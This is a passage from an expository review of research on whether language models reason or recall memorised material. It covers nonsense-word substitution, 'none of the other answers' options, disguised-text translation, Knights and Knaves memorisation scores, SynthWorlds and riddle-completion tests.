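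Rewriting the options can remove a clue. One question was about the best way to demonstrate a reaction that releases heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer, Gemini chose the bottle.

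### Making "none of the others" correct

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, found a way to modify any suitable question without inventing words. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became correct, so a model could no longer succeed by recognising the right answer. They tested 16 models on MMLU and on a private set of unpublished Spanish university entrance questions.

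On the English version of MMLU, scores fell from 89% to 65% for o3-mini, from 86% to 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 66% to 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On average, the models lost 57% of their original score on MMLU and 50% on the private questions, where leaked questions cannot explain the loss.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues say that replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers" forces models to reason. The replacement also changes the task, more clearly than an invented name does. In the original question, a solver can pick an option that is obviously right and ignore the others. In the new one, the solver has to reject the other three options or work out the answer independently and notice that it is missing.

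Some of the loss may also come from a bias against the new option. Six of the 16 models scored below 25% on the altered English MMLU, so they must have been avoiding it. The researchers point out that "none of the others" is common in exams but seldom correct, and models may have learned this. A useful control would be to replace a wrong option with the phrase. If scores rose, bias against the phrase would be part of the explanation.

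The translated questions were meant as a further test for memorisation, because a model is less likely to have seen them. The 2025 paper reports larger losses in the original language, but its table gives an average loss on MMLU of 57% in English and 58% in the Spanish translation, and about 50% in both languages on the private questions. In a later summary, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) describe the differences between languages as minimal. They also report that models trained for reasoning lose much less than others, and that a model's size does not reliably predict its loss.

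Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *ReMedQA* that medical multiple-choice benchmarks still need work, even though accuracy on them is close to the maximum.

### Exams without options

Leaving out the options removes all these clues. Chandak and colleagues have the model write its own answer, then ask a second model whether that answer means the same as the official one. They tested this on difficult maths problems, for which a program can check the answers reliably. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the program and 1 is perfect agreement, the second model's verdicts scored up to 0.98. Multiple-choice results for the same problems scored 0.26, mostly because the model picked right answers that it could not produce by itself.

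The method works only for questions that still have a single right answer when the options are removed. The enzyme question has several, because enzyme tests can identify carriers of more than one inherited disease, and a model that named a correct disease other than the expected one would be marked wrong. Such a question would need to be rewritten first, for example to describe the missing enzyme and ask for the disease.

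## Recovering the original text from nonsense words

In the exam about the Glianorex, models found many of the answers in the ordinary words around the invented ones. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, showed that a language model can recover much more from ordinary words. Given a passage in which nearly every meaningful word is nonsense, it can write something close to the original. Gary Lupyan, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who works at Google, published the paper in January 2026 and revised it in March.

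Their result is relevant to success premise 2, that no stored knowledge about an item's words gives the answer. An invented word stops the model from using such knowledge only if the model can't work out which real word it replaced.

### The toves and the gostak

People can get some meaning out of nonsense too, and Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas give two famous examples. In Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" (1871), the "slithy toves" gyre and gimble in the wabe. Readers don't know what a tove is, but they can tell that toves are things, that "slithy" describes them, and that gyring is something they do. Anyone who reads Andrew Ingraham's sentence "The gostak distims the doshes" (1903) as English can tell that there is more than one dosh, that distimming is something one can do to doshes, and that a gostak does it.

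Ingraham's sentence later inspired *The Gostak* (2001), a text adventure game written in this kind of language. Players type commands and have to learn the vocabulary from the game's replies. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas had a language model play it. The model first tried to "inspect" and "look" at some glauds, and each time the game replied "That's not a dape I recognise." Then it tried "vorl", and the game prompted it to choose one of five glauds. After about ten minutes of play, the model correctly defined a dape as a command, but many of its other definitions were vague. It defined "distim" as activating or interacting with objects.

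One of the model's failures was mostly a copying error. The game reported that a gitch "tunks" the player, and the model tried to "tunik" the gitch in return, which the game rejected. Unfamiliar words are harder to copy correctly than ordinary ones, so this is a small example of drop premise 2 failing.

### Disguising a passage

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas disguise a text by replacing its content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, with random pseudowords. They keep the word order, word endings, punctuation, capital letters, numbers, and function words such as "the", "if" and "from". A repeated word usually gets the same pseudoword each time. They then ask a model to translate the result into ordinary English.

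One disguised sentence is "He dwushed a ghanc zawk." By itself, it could mean that he ate a toasted bagel or bought a used book. In context, a model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair." The original, from an unpublished text, was "He dragged a second chair." The context was just as nonsensical, but it contained clues. A few lines earlier, a woman "ghunged up a staught zawk, and thwuiffed down". People often pull up a chair and sit down, and few other objects fit between "up" and "down" here.

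Another passage explains how federal law overrides state law in the United States. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated a version in pseudowords. Gemini 3 Pro got a harder version in which every content word was "BLANK", with only its ending left. These are parts of the result:

| Original | Disguised | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| In the United States, federal law has priority over any particular state's law | In the BLANK BLANK, BLANK BLANK has BLANK over any BLANK BLANK's BLANK | In the United States, federal law has precedence over any state government's authority |
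| the labels of medical devices | the BLANKs of BLANK BLANKs | the labels of cigarette packages |
| federal courts barred Massachusetts from enforcing this law | BLANK BLANKs BLANKed BLANK from BLANKing this BLANK | federal courts blocked Massachusetts from enforcing this legislation |

Gemini identified the right state but the wrong product. The original is about hearing aids, so the model was not simply reciting it. It may have remembered part of the passage, or it may have drawn on a real dispute over cigarette advertising in Massachusetts, where the US Supreme Court struck down some of the state's restrictions in 2001 because they conflicted with federal law. The output alone does not show which.

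### Texts too new to remember

To rule out memory of the text itself, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas used an ESPN story about American football on the day it appeared and a Reddit post that was a few days old. Gemini translated "blything him a stauce-weash thilm for $12 proose" from the ESPN story as "offering him a one-year deal for $12 million". The dollar sign and the number were unchanged, and a model can guess the rest from what players typically earn. Gemini also named two real teams, the Giants and the Eagles, neither of which was in the story.

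The Reddit poster had bought ontbijtspek, a Dutch breakfast bacon, and wondered whether it was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 translated the disguised post twice, the second time after the researchers had restored one place name, "Netherlands".

| Original | Disguised | First translation | With "Netherlands" restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ontbijtspek | psive | MSG | rookvlees |
| breakfast bacon | smurg zadd | Ajinomoto | smoked beef |
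| in both English and Dutch | in both Frare and Nebb | on Google and Wikipedia | in both English and Dutch |
| "heat thoroughly" | "phelse phroose" | "flavor enhancer" | "raw beef" |

Even the first translation preserved the situation, in which someone has bought an unfamiliar product in a grocery store, tasted it, and can't find a clear answer about whether it is safe. The place name then let o3 use information about Dutch food, and the second translation was much closer to the original.

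The translation had beef instead of pork, and it also lost the instruction to heat the meat thoroughly, which is an important safety instruction. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas say that the change of meat was the only substantive difference left, which is too generous to the translation.

The model also translated the same pseudoword in different ways instead of treating it as a code for one word. "Sprebb" stands for "raw" in three places. In the second translation it became part of "raw meat" in one sentence, "cold" in another and "straight from the package" in the last. Each phrase makes sense in its sentence, but a solver that kept the meaning fixed would have had to find one word that fits all three. Loose guesses like these can produce a good paraphrase, but they would fail on a deduction item, where a name must mean the same thing each time.

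### How much comes back on average

Because a few examples cannot show how often this works, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also disguised 150 passages of about 250 words each from fiction, podcasts, and film and television scripts. They compared each translation with the original using an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical texts have a similarity of 1.

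*The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, a follow-up by Lupyan and Yang (2026), gives fuller results. The average similarity between the translations and the original texts was 0.59, compared with a baseline of 0.43. That is (0.59 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43) ≈ 28% of the way from the baseline to a perfect match, so the typical translation is much further from its original than the best examples suggest. Smaller models and models not trained for reasoning mostly failed.

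The score is also hard to interpret in the middle of its range. One sentence describes an old mare grazing in a sunny pasture. When the model saw only a little of the text, it wrote about a woman pacing in a small room, and the similarity was 0.37. With more context, it wrote about a young person playing near a path, and the similarity rose to 0.64, which is above the average for the 150 passages even though the translation mentions neither a horse nor grass. Lupyan and Yang acknowledge that, in the middle range, translations that capture the gist but lose most details score about the same as translations with the wrong gist and some correct details.

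They also tried five variations of the disguise, four of which made the translations significantly worse. The other replaced every content word with "BLANK", which hides whether two words are the same. This made no difference on average, though the results varied more from passage to passage. The models evidently got little overall benefit from seeing which words were repeated.

The models translated common words best. The frequency of the original word predicted the quality of its translation more strongly than the number of times it occurred in the passage or how well the rest of the passage was translated. This is partly what one would expect from a solver that guesses common words when unsure, but Lupyan and Yang have good evidence that the models use the whole passage. In one text, the models consistently translated "my BLANK and I" with "partner" or "spouse", while in a disguised passage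 about dog training the same phrase could become "my dog and I".

They infer that models closely combine grammar, word meanings and knowledge of the world. This fits an earlier finding in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) that programs trained to extract grammar from a model's internal activity do worse on jabberwocky sentences.

### Recognising a text and reconstructing one

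These experiments involve two easily confused abilities, partially recalling a text the model has seen and using stored knowledge of similar texts to reconstruct one it has never seen.

The clearest case of partial recall is the opening of *Great Expectations*, the only text a model recovered almost completely, with a similarity of 0.99. The model translated "My skelt's swoaf frurg being Strizz, and my Whulge frurg Phelve" as "My father's family name being Pirrip, and my Christian name Philip". Grammar and general knowledge might suggest "father" and "name", but nothing in the disguised sentence points to "Pirrip". The model must have remembered it from the novel or from something written about it.

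Lupyan and Yang reply that a "stochastic parrot" should not be able to do this even if it has read the book. Critics use the phrase for language models, which they say string words together by probability, without meaning. Lupyan and Yang have a point, because the model had to find the right book from little more than function words and word endings, but finding the book is still a way of retrieving the words from memory.

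Another of their examples may be partial recall. A model translated a summary about one "Wourge Phrear-gwurr" as the story of a man called Chow who moves into an apartment building with his wife. No rule of English turns "Wourge" into "Chow", but the hero of the film *In the Mood for Love* is called Chow Mo-wan, which has a hyphen in the same place. The film also begins when he and his wife move into a new building.

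No model could have seen the sports story or the Reddit post in training, however. Lupyan and Yang also compared texts that had probably been in the training data with similar ones that had not. The average similarities were 0.69 and 0.61, respectively, and the difference was not statistically reliable. A fairly good translation therefore does not require prior exposure, although exposure may still help.

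Partial recall is the more serious problem for a test with invented words. A disguised copy of a published question is still a close copy, so success premise 1 fails along with premise 2. A model that recognises the question may remember the answer without solving anything. Writing new questions prevents this.

A model can still reconstruct the original text. Suppose a new question asks what a doctor should do for a patient who "frobs" too much and has a damaged "plint". If the rest of the passage shows that the patient drinks and has liver disease, the model can answer from medical knowledge. Success premise 1 holds, but premise 2 fails, because the model knows about the words that the nonsense replaced.

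### Why it helps to define the terms

A question that states everything needed to answer it is less exposed to this problem. The florp question is short, so the model has little to translate from. More importantly, there is no original text to recover. Florps could be sparrows, roses or violins, and the argument would be valid in each case. PrOntoQA's random hierarchies don't correspond to real animals either, so a model would gain nothing by trying to decode "wumpus".

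Decoding can even lead to a wrong answer. Suppose all florps are tazzles and all dringles are tazzles. Does it follow that all florps are dringles? A model might translate florps as cats, dringles as mammals and tazzles as animals, which fits the premises, and answer yes because all cats are mammals. But the conclusion does not follow, because the premises also hold if dringles are dogs. A test with enough items like this would detect a solver that relied on its translations.

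Renamed planning problems are in between. Their rules are stated in full, but a model that recognises the original problem, as Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes did, can recall a method for solving it.

The "BLANK" version would also be a useful control for nonsense-word questions. The florp question would become "All BLANKs are BLANKs. All BLANKs are BLANKs. Does it follow that all BLANKs are BLANKs?" This has no definite answer, because valid and invalid arrangements of the three terms now look identical. A model that solves the original by tracking the nonsense words from premise to premise should lose its advantage. Any remaining success would have to come from words such as "all", "some" and "not". For example, a model could reject every syllogism with two negative premises without reading the nonsense words, because none of them is valid. Comparing scores with and without the nonsense words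 would show how much of a result depends on the links between statements. Showing a model only the answer options is a similar control for multiple-choice exams.

Stated rules can also conflict with what a model has learned from ordinary text. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages that combine rare or unknown features and asked five models to use them (counting one model twice, with and without written reasoning). The models saw no example sentences, and familiar word patterns often led away from the right answer. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules most models did. A few translations matched a complicated answer key exactly. The researchers present this as proof that some abstraction occurs but explicitly do not call it human-like understanding. The results are good evidence that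 a model can use a rule it has just read even when familiar patterns favour a different answer.

### What "pattern matching" means

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas use their translations to answer the common criticism that language models merely match patterns and do not reason. They argue that pattern matching is a key ingredient of intelligence, in people as well as in machines. In their view, a language consists largely of patterns, from fixed idioms to general frames such as "someone gives someone something", and combining many vague patterns can determine a precise meaning.

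Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, use the term in the opposite way. They ask whether reasoning models are capable of "generalizable reasoning" or rely on "different forms of pattern matching". They gave models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 four kinds of puzzle that could be enlarged without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, much as Petty and colleagues found with invented grammars. Giving the models an algorithm for the solution did not help.

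*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote, replies that such tests may fail to "distinguish reasoning from typing". Moving *n* disks takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks, so a limit of 64,000 tokens would leave fewer than two tokens per move. This objection is fair for the largest puzzles, but it does not explain failures with eight disks, which need only 255 moves.

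The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need more than patterns. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he says that intelligent systems need variables and operations that apply to any value, just as the equation *y* = 3*x* + 2 works for any *x*. By this standard, reasoning about florps should be just as easy as reasoning about sparrows, which is the idea behind the drop argument. Marcus also says that neural networks learn well but generalise poorly, and that they improve when they can run computer code.

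Gemini 3.1 Pro solved renamed planning problems without tools, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model needs outside code to handle unfamiliar names. But Marcus also counts searching through alternatives, which reasoning models do in writing, as a technique borrowed from symbolic AI. By that definition, Gemini's success may support the argument for combining neural networks with symbolic AI.

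Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas answer that indifference to content describes calculators better than people. Many adults who can define an even number still mistake 798 for an odd one. People who know that triangles have three sides leave out lopsided ones when they pick triangles from a set of pictures. These errors show that human reasoning often depends on content, but not that it always does. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas accept that people are capable of rigorous logic and attribute it to tools such as notation, diagrams and language. They therefore agree with Marcus that people can apply a rule regardless of content, but disagree with him about whether this ability is basic to thought or something people achieve with the help of such tools.

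Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) test this disagreement in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*. Irrelevant details should affect a pattern matcher but not a solver with an abstract model of the situation. They gave everyday problems to 142 people and 46 language models. If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali. The same is true of a painting, but problems about such nearby objects were harder for both people and models than problems about distant cities. They then altered the activity of individual neurons in models and found that neurons sensitive to content were mainly responsible for the models' similarity to people.

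These results support the claim that people and many models make similar mistakes for similar reasons. The evidence is weaker for the strongest models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, compared with 71% for people, and those two models' answers were less similar to people's.

Some evidence suggests that people can also do a little of what the models did with disguised texts. In an earlier experiment that Lupyan and Yang describe, 38% of adults who had read a disguised children's story of about 600 words once correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", which had replaced "cricket". No one who had not read the story chose that answer. Even so, the models' performance on long passages is far beyond anything that researchers have shown in people.

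Other replies to the paper accept its results but dispute what they mean. Eryk Salvaggio's January 2026 reply, *Unreasonable Effectiveness*, in the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, defends the "stochastic parrot" description. Salvaggio argues that a model can transform the structure of a text without thinking, and that this structure comes from the person who wrote the prompt. Salvaggio suggests that in the legal passage, the wording of the US Constitution's Supremacy Clause survived the blanks and triggered recall of the text. But the passage is a modern explanation of the principle, with an example about hearing aids, and does not use the clause's wording.

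Salvaggio is right that a person supplied the structure in all of these experiments. The same is true of every reasoning test, since the question has to contain the information the solver needs. The model still has to supply the knowledge that connects the structure to Dutch sandwich meat. A more worrying observation in the post is that models given word problems about nonsense things sometimes just counted the words that looked like nouns. This is pattern matching in the narrow sense that critics have in mind, and it can produce a right answer.

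Much of the dispute comes from calling both of these things "pattern matching". As Zimmerman and colleagues point out, if patterns can be arbitrarily abstract, nearly everything a model does is pattern matching, and the question is which patterns it uses. Pattern matching in that sense includes valid deduction, so it is no objection to success premise 3, but counting nouns is, because it gives the right answer only when the question happens to suit it.

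In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues define pattern matching more narrowly, in a way that experiments can test. Roughly, a model matches patterns when it treats parts of an input as interchangeable because they have had the same effect in its training examples. This definition predicts which new combinations the model should and should not be able to handle. If the model succeeds on combinations that it should not be able to handle, this kind of pattern matching cannot explain its success.

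## Experiments that vary what the model has already seen

To apply a definition like that, researchers have to know what the training examples contained. Invented words make a model unlikely to recall an answer, but they do not measure how much the model has seen or how much that helps. Some experiments therefore control what a model sees, and others directly test what it remembers.

### The same facts by two routes

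Researchers can give a model a new fact by putting it in the prompt along with the question, or by fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training on a small set of texts that contain the fact. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods using facts about nonsense things, mainly with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

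Their richest data set describes 110 categories of animals and objects, with properties and relations copied from the real world. Every noun, verb and adjective is a pseudoword, so dogs are "gruds", mammals are "abmes" and "warm-blooded" is "rony". The facts are spread over 2,200 short texts, and there are four kinds of test question:

| Question | What the texts contain | What the model has to infer |
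|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | A fact | The same fact in other words |
| Reversal | Gruds are a type of abmes | Abmes include gruds |
| Syllogism | Gruds are abmes, and abmes are rony | Gruds are rony |
| New category | Only which larger category it belongs to | Everything that follows from this |

If the texts say that telks are zept, a wrong option might be "gruds are zept", so a model can't find the answer just by noticing which words occur in statements of that kind. The pseudowords have four or five letters and use sound combinations plausible in English, because odder strings might split into awkward tokens.

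Overall, the model did better with the facts in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them. The advantage was clearest for reversals and syllogisms and minimal for new categories, which were hard with either method. Prompting had this advantage even though the researchers included only a random eighth of the largest data sets to keep the prompt manageable.

On a smaller set of 69 nonsense syllogisms, the fine-tuned model did somewhat better than chance. Some of the success after fine-tuning may not have come from deduction. Lampinen and colleagues point out that training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" could make "All X include Z" more probable by association alone. The same association gives wrong answers for most other forms of syllogism.

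Training and prompting differed most on a data set about fictional celebrities from earlier research. After training on sentences that begin with a name, such as "Daphne Barrington", and continue with a description, such as the title of a film she directed, the model almost never picked the right name for a description. With the whole data set in the prompt, it was nearly always right. Training a model on the relevant facts therefore does not guarantee that it can use them to answer correctly.

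The researchers then replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, and the model's score with all the data in the prompt dropped considerably. Memory cannot explain this substitution gap, because Daphne Barrington does not exist and the model scored close to chance before it saw the data. The result contradicts drop premise 2, that nothing else about the item became harder. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that models use a long prompt less well when it is full of unfamiliar words.

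They also improved fine-tuning by having a model write out what followed from the training texts and adding these inferences to the training data. The fine-tuned model then often did better than the model given the facts in its prompt. When a model fine-tuned this way answers a syllogism correctly, it may be recalling a conclusion that a model worked out before the test.

### Memorising puzzles and learning to solve them

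In Knights and Knaves puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, fine-tuned models on such puzzles and then made small changes to the puzzles. In one puzzle, Oliver says that he is a knight and that Jacob is a knave. Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight.

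If Jacob is a knight, his statement is true, so Oliver is a knight too. If Jacob is a knave, his statement is false, so the two men are of different kinds, and Oliver is again a knight. Oliver is therefore telling the truth, and Jacob is a knave.

In the altered version, Oliver says that both of them are knights. Jacob's statement still makes Oliver a knight, but now Jacob must be one as well. Only one word has changed and the puzzle is solved the same way, but a model that repeats the memorised answer gets it wrong.

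The researchers' memorisation score is

LiMem = Acc × (1 − CR),

where Acc is the share of puzzles that the model solves and CR is the share of those that it still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and 45 of them survive the change, its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45.

A solver with no memory can also have a positive score. If it has an independent 70% chance of solving any puzzle, its score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Comparing scores on training puzzles and new ones is therefore more informative than looking at one score alone. Xie and colleagues generally found higher scores on the training puzzles, as expected if the models had memorised some of them.

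Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini were fine-tuned on puzzles with two to eight characters, usually 1,000 puzzles at a time. Some training sets included worked solutions and others only the answers. GPT-4o mini learned to solve nearly all of the easier training puzzles. On training puzzles with eight characters, memorisation scores were around 0.5, so a model could solve about half of these puzzles only in their original form.

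Changing the wording generally had less effect than changing the logic. The researchers gave the characters unusual names such as Zephyr, called them saints and sinners, or reordered their statements. None of this changes the answer, so a model that recognises the puzzle can still give the one it memorised. A test that only renamed things would have missed much of the memorisation.

The exception was a change of wording that made knights lie and knaves tell the truth. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and Llama's memorisation score was about 0.8. The researchers suggest that the model did not apply the new definition because people usually think of knights as honourable. If so, the score partly reflects stored knowledge about knights, not just memorised puzzles.

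The models also got better at puzzles they had never seen. After training on 10,000 eight-character puzzles with only the answers, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. Each character is a knight or a knave, so a random guess at all eight is right once in 256 times. There are about 10<sup>24</sup> puzzles of this size, far too many to memorise. Training on puzzles of one size usually helped with other sizes too.

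Llama's memorisation score rose during training, even though it could still solve a growing share of the training puzzles it had solved after they were changed. Both can happen because the score also depends on how many puzzles the model solves. Suppose that it first solves 40% of the puzzles and fails on 80% of those after a change, which gives a score of 0.32. If it later solves all of them and fails on only half after a change, the score is 0.50. By then it has memorised more answers and also become more consistent.

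A model that has practised on a benchmark such as PrOntoQA may have both memorised some puzzles and learned to chain statements together. Evidence that it memorised some puzzles is therefore not evidence that it can't reason about others. Its success on new puzzles also doesn't show that it solved the old ones by reasoning.

What the models learned is less clear. Xie and colleagues found that Llama improved even when every answer in its training data was wrong, but GPT-4o mini did not. They note that a wrong answer could still give some of the characters their correct roles. But if each number of errors from one to five was equally likely, a five-character puzzle had three wrong roles on average, which is a strange basis for learning logic. Perhaps Llama partly learned how to present an answer. The researchers also leave open whether the models learned shortcuts that work only for some puzzles.

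### Two copies of the same world

Fine-tuning adds a little to what a model knows, but most of its knowledge comes from pretraining, which outside researchers can't control. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) instead compared how models perform in a world they have read about and in a copy they haven't. They generated two sets of 6,290 linked pages from 161,000 facts in Wikidata, a public database. Both sets contain the same facts in almost the same sentences, but one uses real names and the other uses invented ones.

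The invented names are consistent with one another. Vancouver becomes Metronis, and George Vancouver, after whom the city is named, becomes Altheon Metronis. Dates move forward by 39 years. The science fiction writer Robert Silverberg, born in 1935, becomes Yardley Raleth Quor, born in 1974, who wins an award in 2043. Ordinary words such as "novelist" stay the same, so a model can still use its general knowledge of novelists.

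The experiments with disguised passages showed that a model may recover the original from such clues. The researchers therefore told GPT-5 mini that each page described something real under a false name, asked it to guess what, and removed every page it identified. A stronger model might still recognise some of the rest. The page for Mumbai, for example, keeps exactly how long the city spent under different rulers.

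The researchers measure the substitution gap between the two worlds and call it the knowledge advantage. One task has 1,200 questions, each combining two to four facts from different pages. An example is who gave their name to the city where Ryan Reynolds was born. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the words of an answer match those of the official one.

Without the pages, the six models scored about 20 on the real questions and almost nothing on the invented ones. This gap measures knowledge, because the models couldn't know where an invented person was born without reading it. The gap doesn't show that the test questions had leaked, since the models could have combined facts from Wikipedia. The gap on unpublished linguistics puzzles also arose without leaked answers.

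Letting the models search the pages did not always reduce the gap:

| Type of access | Change in the gap, GPT-5 mini | Change in the gap, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One search before answering | +4.0 | +1.3 |
| Repeated searches while reasoning | −5.2 | −10.3 |

When the researchers supplied the necessary pages along with some irrelevant ones, the gap disappeared or reversed. Some models did better with invented names, perhaps because memorized facts about the real people and places interfered with their reasoning. The invented names did not make the reasoning harder here, so premise 2 seems to hold. This result differs from that of the experiment with nonsense celebrities, possibly because names like Metronis look like ordinary names, or because ten pages are easier to handle than a very long prompt.

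When the models searched, most of the gap therefore came from finding the right pages rather than from reasoning about them. The search system, which used GPT-5 mini, found those pages less often when the names were invented. A researcher who saw only the final scores might have concluded that the models reasoned worse about unfamiliar things.

In another task, the models had to get from one page to another by clicking links, within 30 steps. When they saw only the links, the gap in success rates was about 30 points for GPT-5 mini and the two Kimi K2 models, and about 20 for the others. Also showing them the text of each page narrowed the gap by 9.3 points for GPT-5 mini and 7.0 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

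The models' written reasoning suggests that a gap remained because they used stored knowledge when reasoning about where to go. On its way to the page about the Brussels metropolitan area, one model reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and would probably link to something about Brussels, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. With only the links visible, 48% of GPT-5 mini's steps and 60% of Gemini's mentioned something the model had not seen on any page. With the text visible, the figures fell to 35% and 15%.

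### Can the model recite the question?

Researchers can also ask a model to complete the question. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) did this with 30 riddles from the internet. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. They also wrote a version of each riddle without the trick, such as one in which the cowboy leaves on Monday.

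Nine models answered each question ten times, and 100 people each answered six questions. The models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones right. The models often answered the altered riddles as if they still contained a trick.

The researchers tested recall by giving each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The table shows how often each model came close to the exact wording and how often it answered correctly.

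| Model | Near-exact completions | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
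| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Models that could complete more of the riddles also solved more of them, with a Spearman correlation of 0.88 (1 means the two rankings agree perfectly). By itself, this is weak evidence that the models answered from memory, because there were only nine models and a more capable model might both remember more and reason better.

A comparison of individual riddles is more convincing. When a model's completion of a riddle was one standard deviation closer to the original wording, the odds of a right answer were 1.43 times as high for the original but 0.76 times as high for the altered version. Greater ability should have helped with both, whereas a memorised answer helps with the original and misleads the model when the trick is gone.

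The exception is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which completed as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved 86% of the altered ones. Like the models trained on Knights and Knaves, it could recall a puzzle and still solve an altered version with a different answer. Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the models used an extended reasoning mode, so the others might have done better with one.

Not all of the altered riddles are good tests of literal reading. One original mentions a railroad crossing, then asks whether you can spell that without any R's. The trick is that the question is about the word "that", which contains no R. The altered version asks about T's, and the official answer is no, because "that" contains a T. This supposedly literal answer depends on the original trick, since someone who takes the question to be about "railroad crossing" should answer yes.

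### Tracing individual tokens

A model may also draw on memory for one step of an otherwise new problem. Li, Chen and colleagues looked for this in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (2025), using the written reasoning of OLMo 2, a model whose training text is public and searchable. Their method, STIM, compares the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens with how often those tokens occur in similar contexts in the training text.

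For each token in the reasoning, they take the 20 candidates *x*<sub>*i*</sub> that the model considered most probable. The local score is

STIM<sub>local</sub> = ρ(*P*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>), *f*(*w x*<sub>*i*</sub>)),

where *P* is the probability of a candidate, *w* is the run of text just before it, *f* is how often the two occur together in the training text, and ρ is again the Spearman correlation. A score near 1 means that the model preferred whatever usually comes next. A long-range score does the same for important words in the question, and a mid-range score for words in the model's own answer so far.

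In one example, OLMo 2 had to count how often "pitanga", a fruit, appeared in a list, and it wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The local score for "5" was 0.81, while the mid-range score was 0.24 and the long-range score was 0.03, so the model may have written a common phrase instead of counting.

Li and colleagues tested arithmetic, counting and capitalisation in familiar and unusual forms. The unusual forms used, for example, numbers in base 2 or rarer fruits. OLMo 2's accuracy on maths word problems fell from 82.0% in the familiar form to 25.6% in the unusual one. Memorisation scores were higher on unusual items in three of the four tasks, although the model might be expected to rely less on memory there. Correct steps had higher scores than wrong ones in familiar problems, but lower scores in unusual problems.

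This complicates the argument that a lower score on changed problems shows the model needed memory to solve the originals. Changing a problem may cause the model to apply memories that don't fit, rather than prevent it from using memory. The score would then fall because of those memories, even if the model could have solved the original without any.

For each wrong token, the researchers checked which of the three scores was highest. In the task where the local score was highest most often, it was highest for 67% of the wrong tokens. They conclude that local memorisation led to as many as 67% of the wrong tokens, which overstates the evidence. One of the three scores always had to be highest, and a high correlation is normal for a language model, which learns to predict common continuations whether or not they are right.

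The scores carry some information about errors. In faulty steps, the token with the highest score was one of the wrong ones 31.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a token chosen at random. GPT-4o labelled which tokens were wrong, so labelling errors may have affected these figures.

### When the training data is secret

The token scores can't be used directly on most commercial models, because researchers can't see the training data to count phrases in it. Li and colleagues knew of only two model families with fully open and searchable training data, and one was too weak at maths for their purposes. Their results suggest how memory may affect other models but don't show what any of those models has seen.

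Researchers can fine-tune some closed models, as the experiments with GPT-4o mini show, but they can't control the data the model was already trained on. Anyone can calculate a closed model's memorisation score by altering puzzles and comparing its answers. But without knowing which puzzles were in the training data, it is hard to distinguish memorised answers from unreliable reasoning.

SynthWorlds uses only a model's answers to estimate how much familiar names help with a task. It cannot show whether that help comes from a leaked question or from general knowledge. Its pages are public, so future models may train on the invented world. Building a new world is cheap. Gu and colleagues spent $372 on the models that generated and checked theirs.

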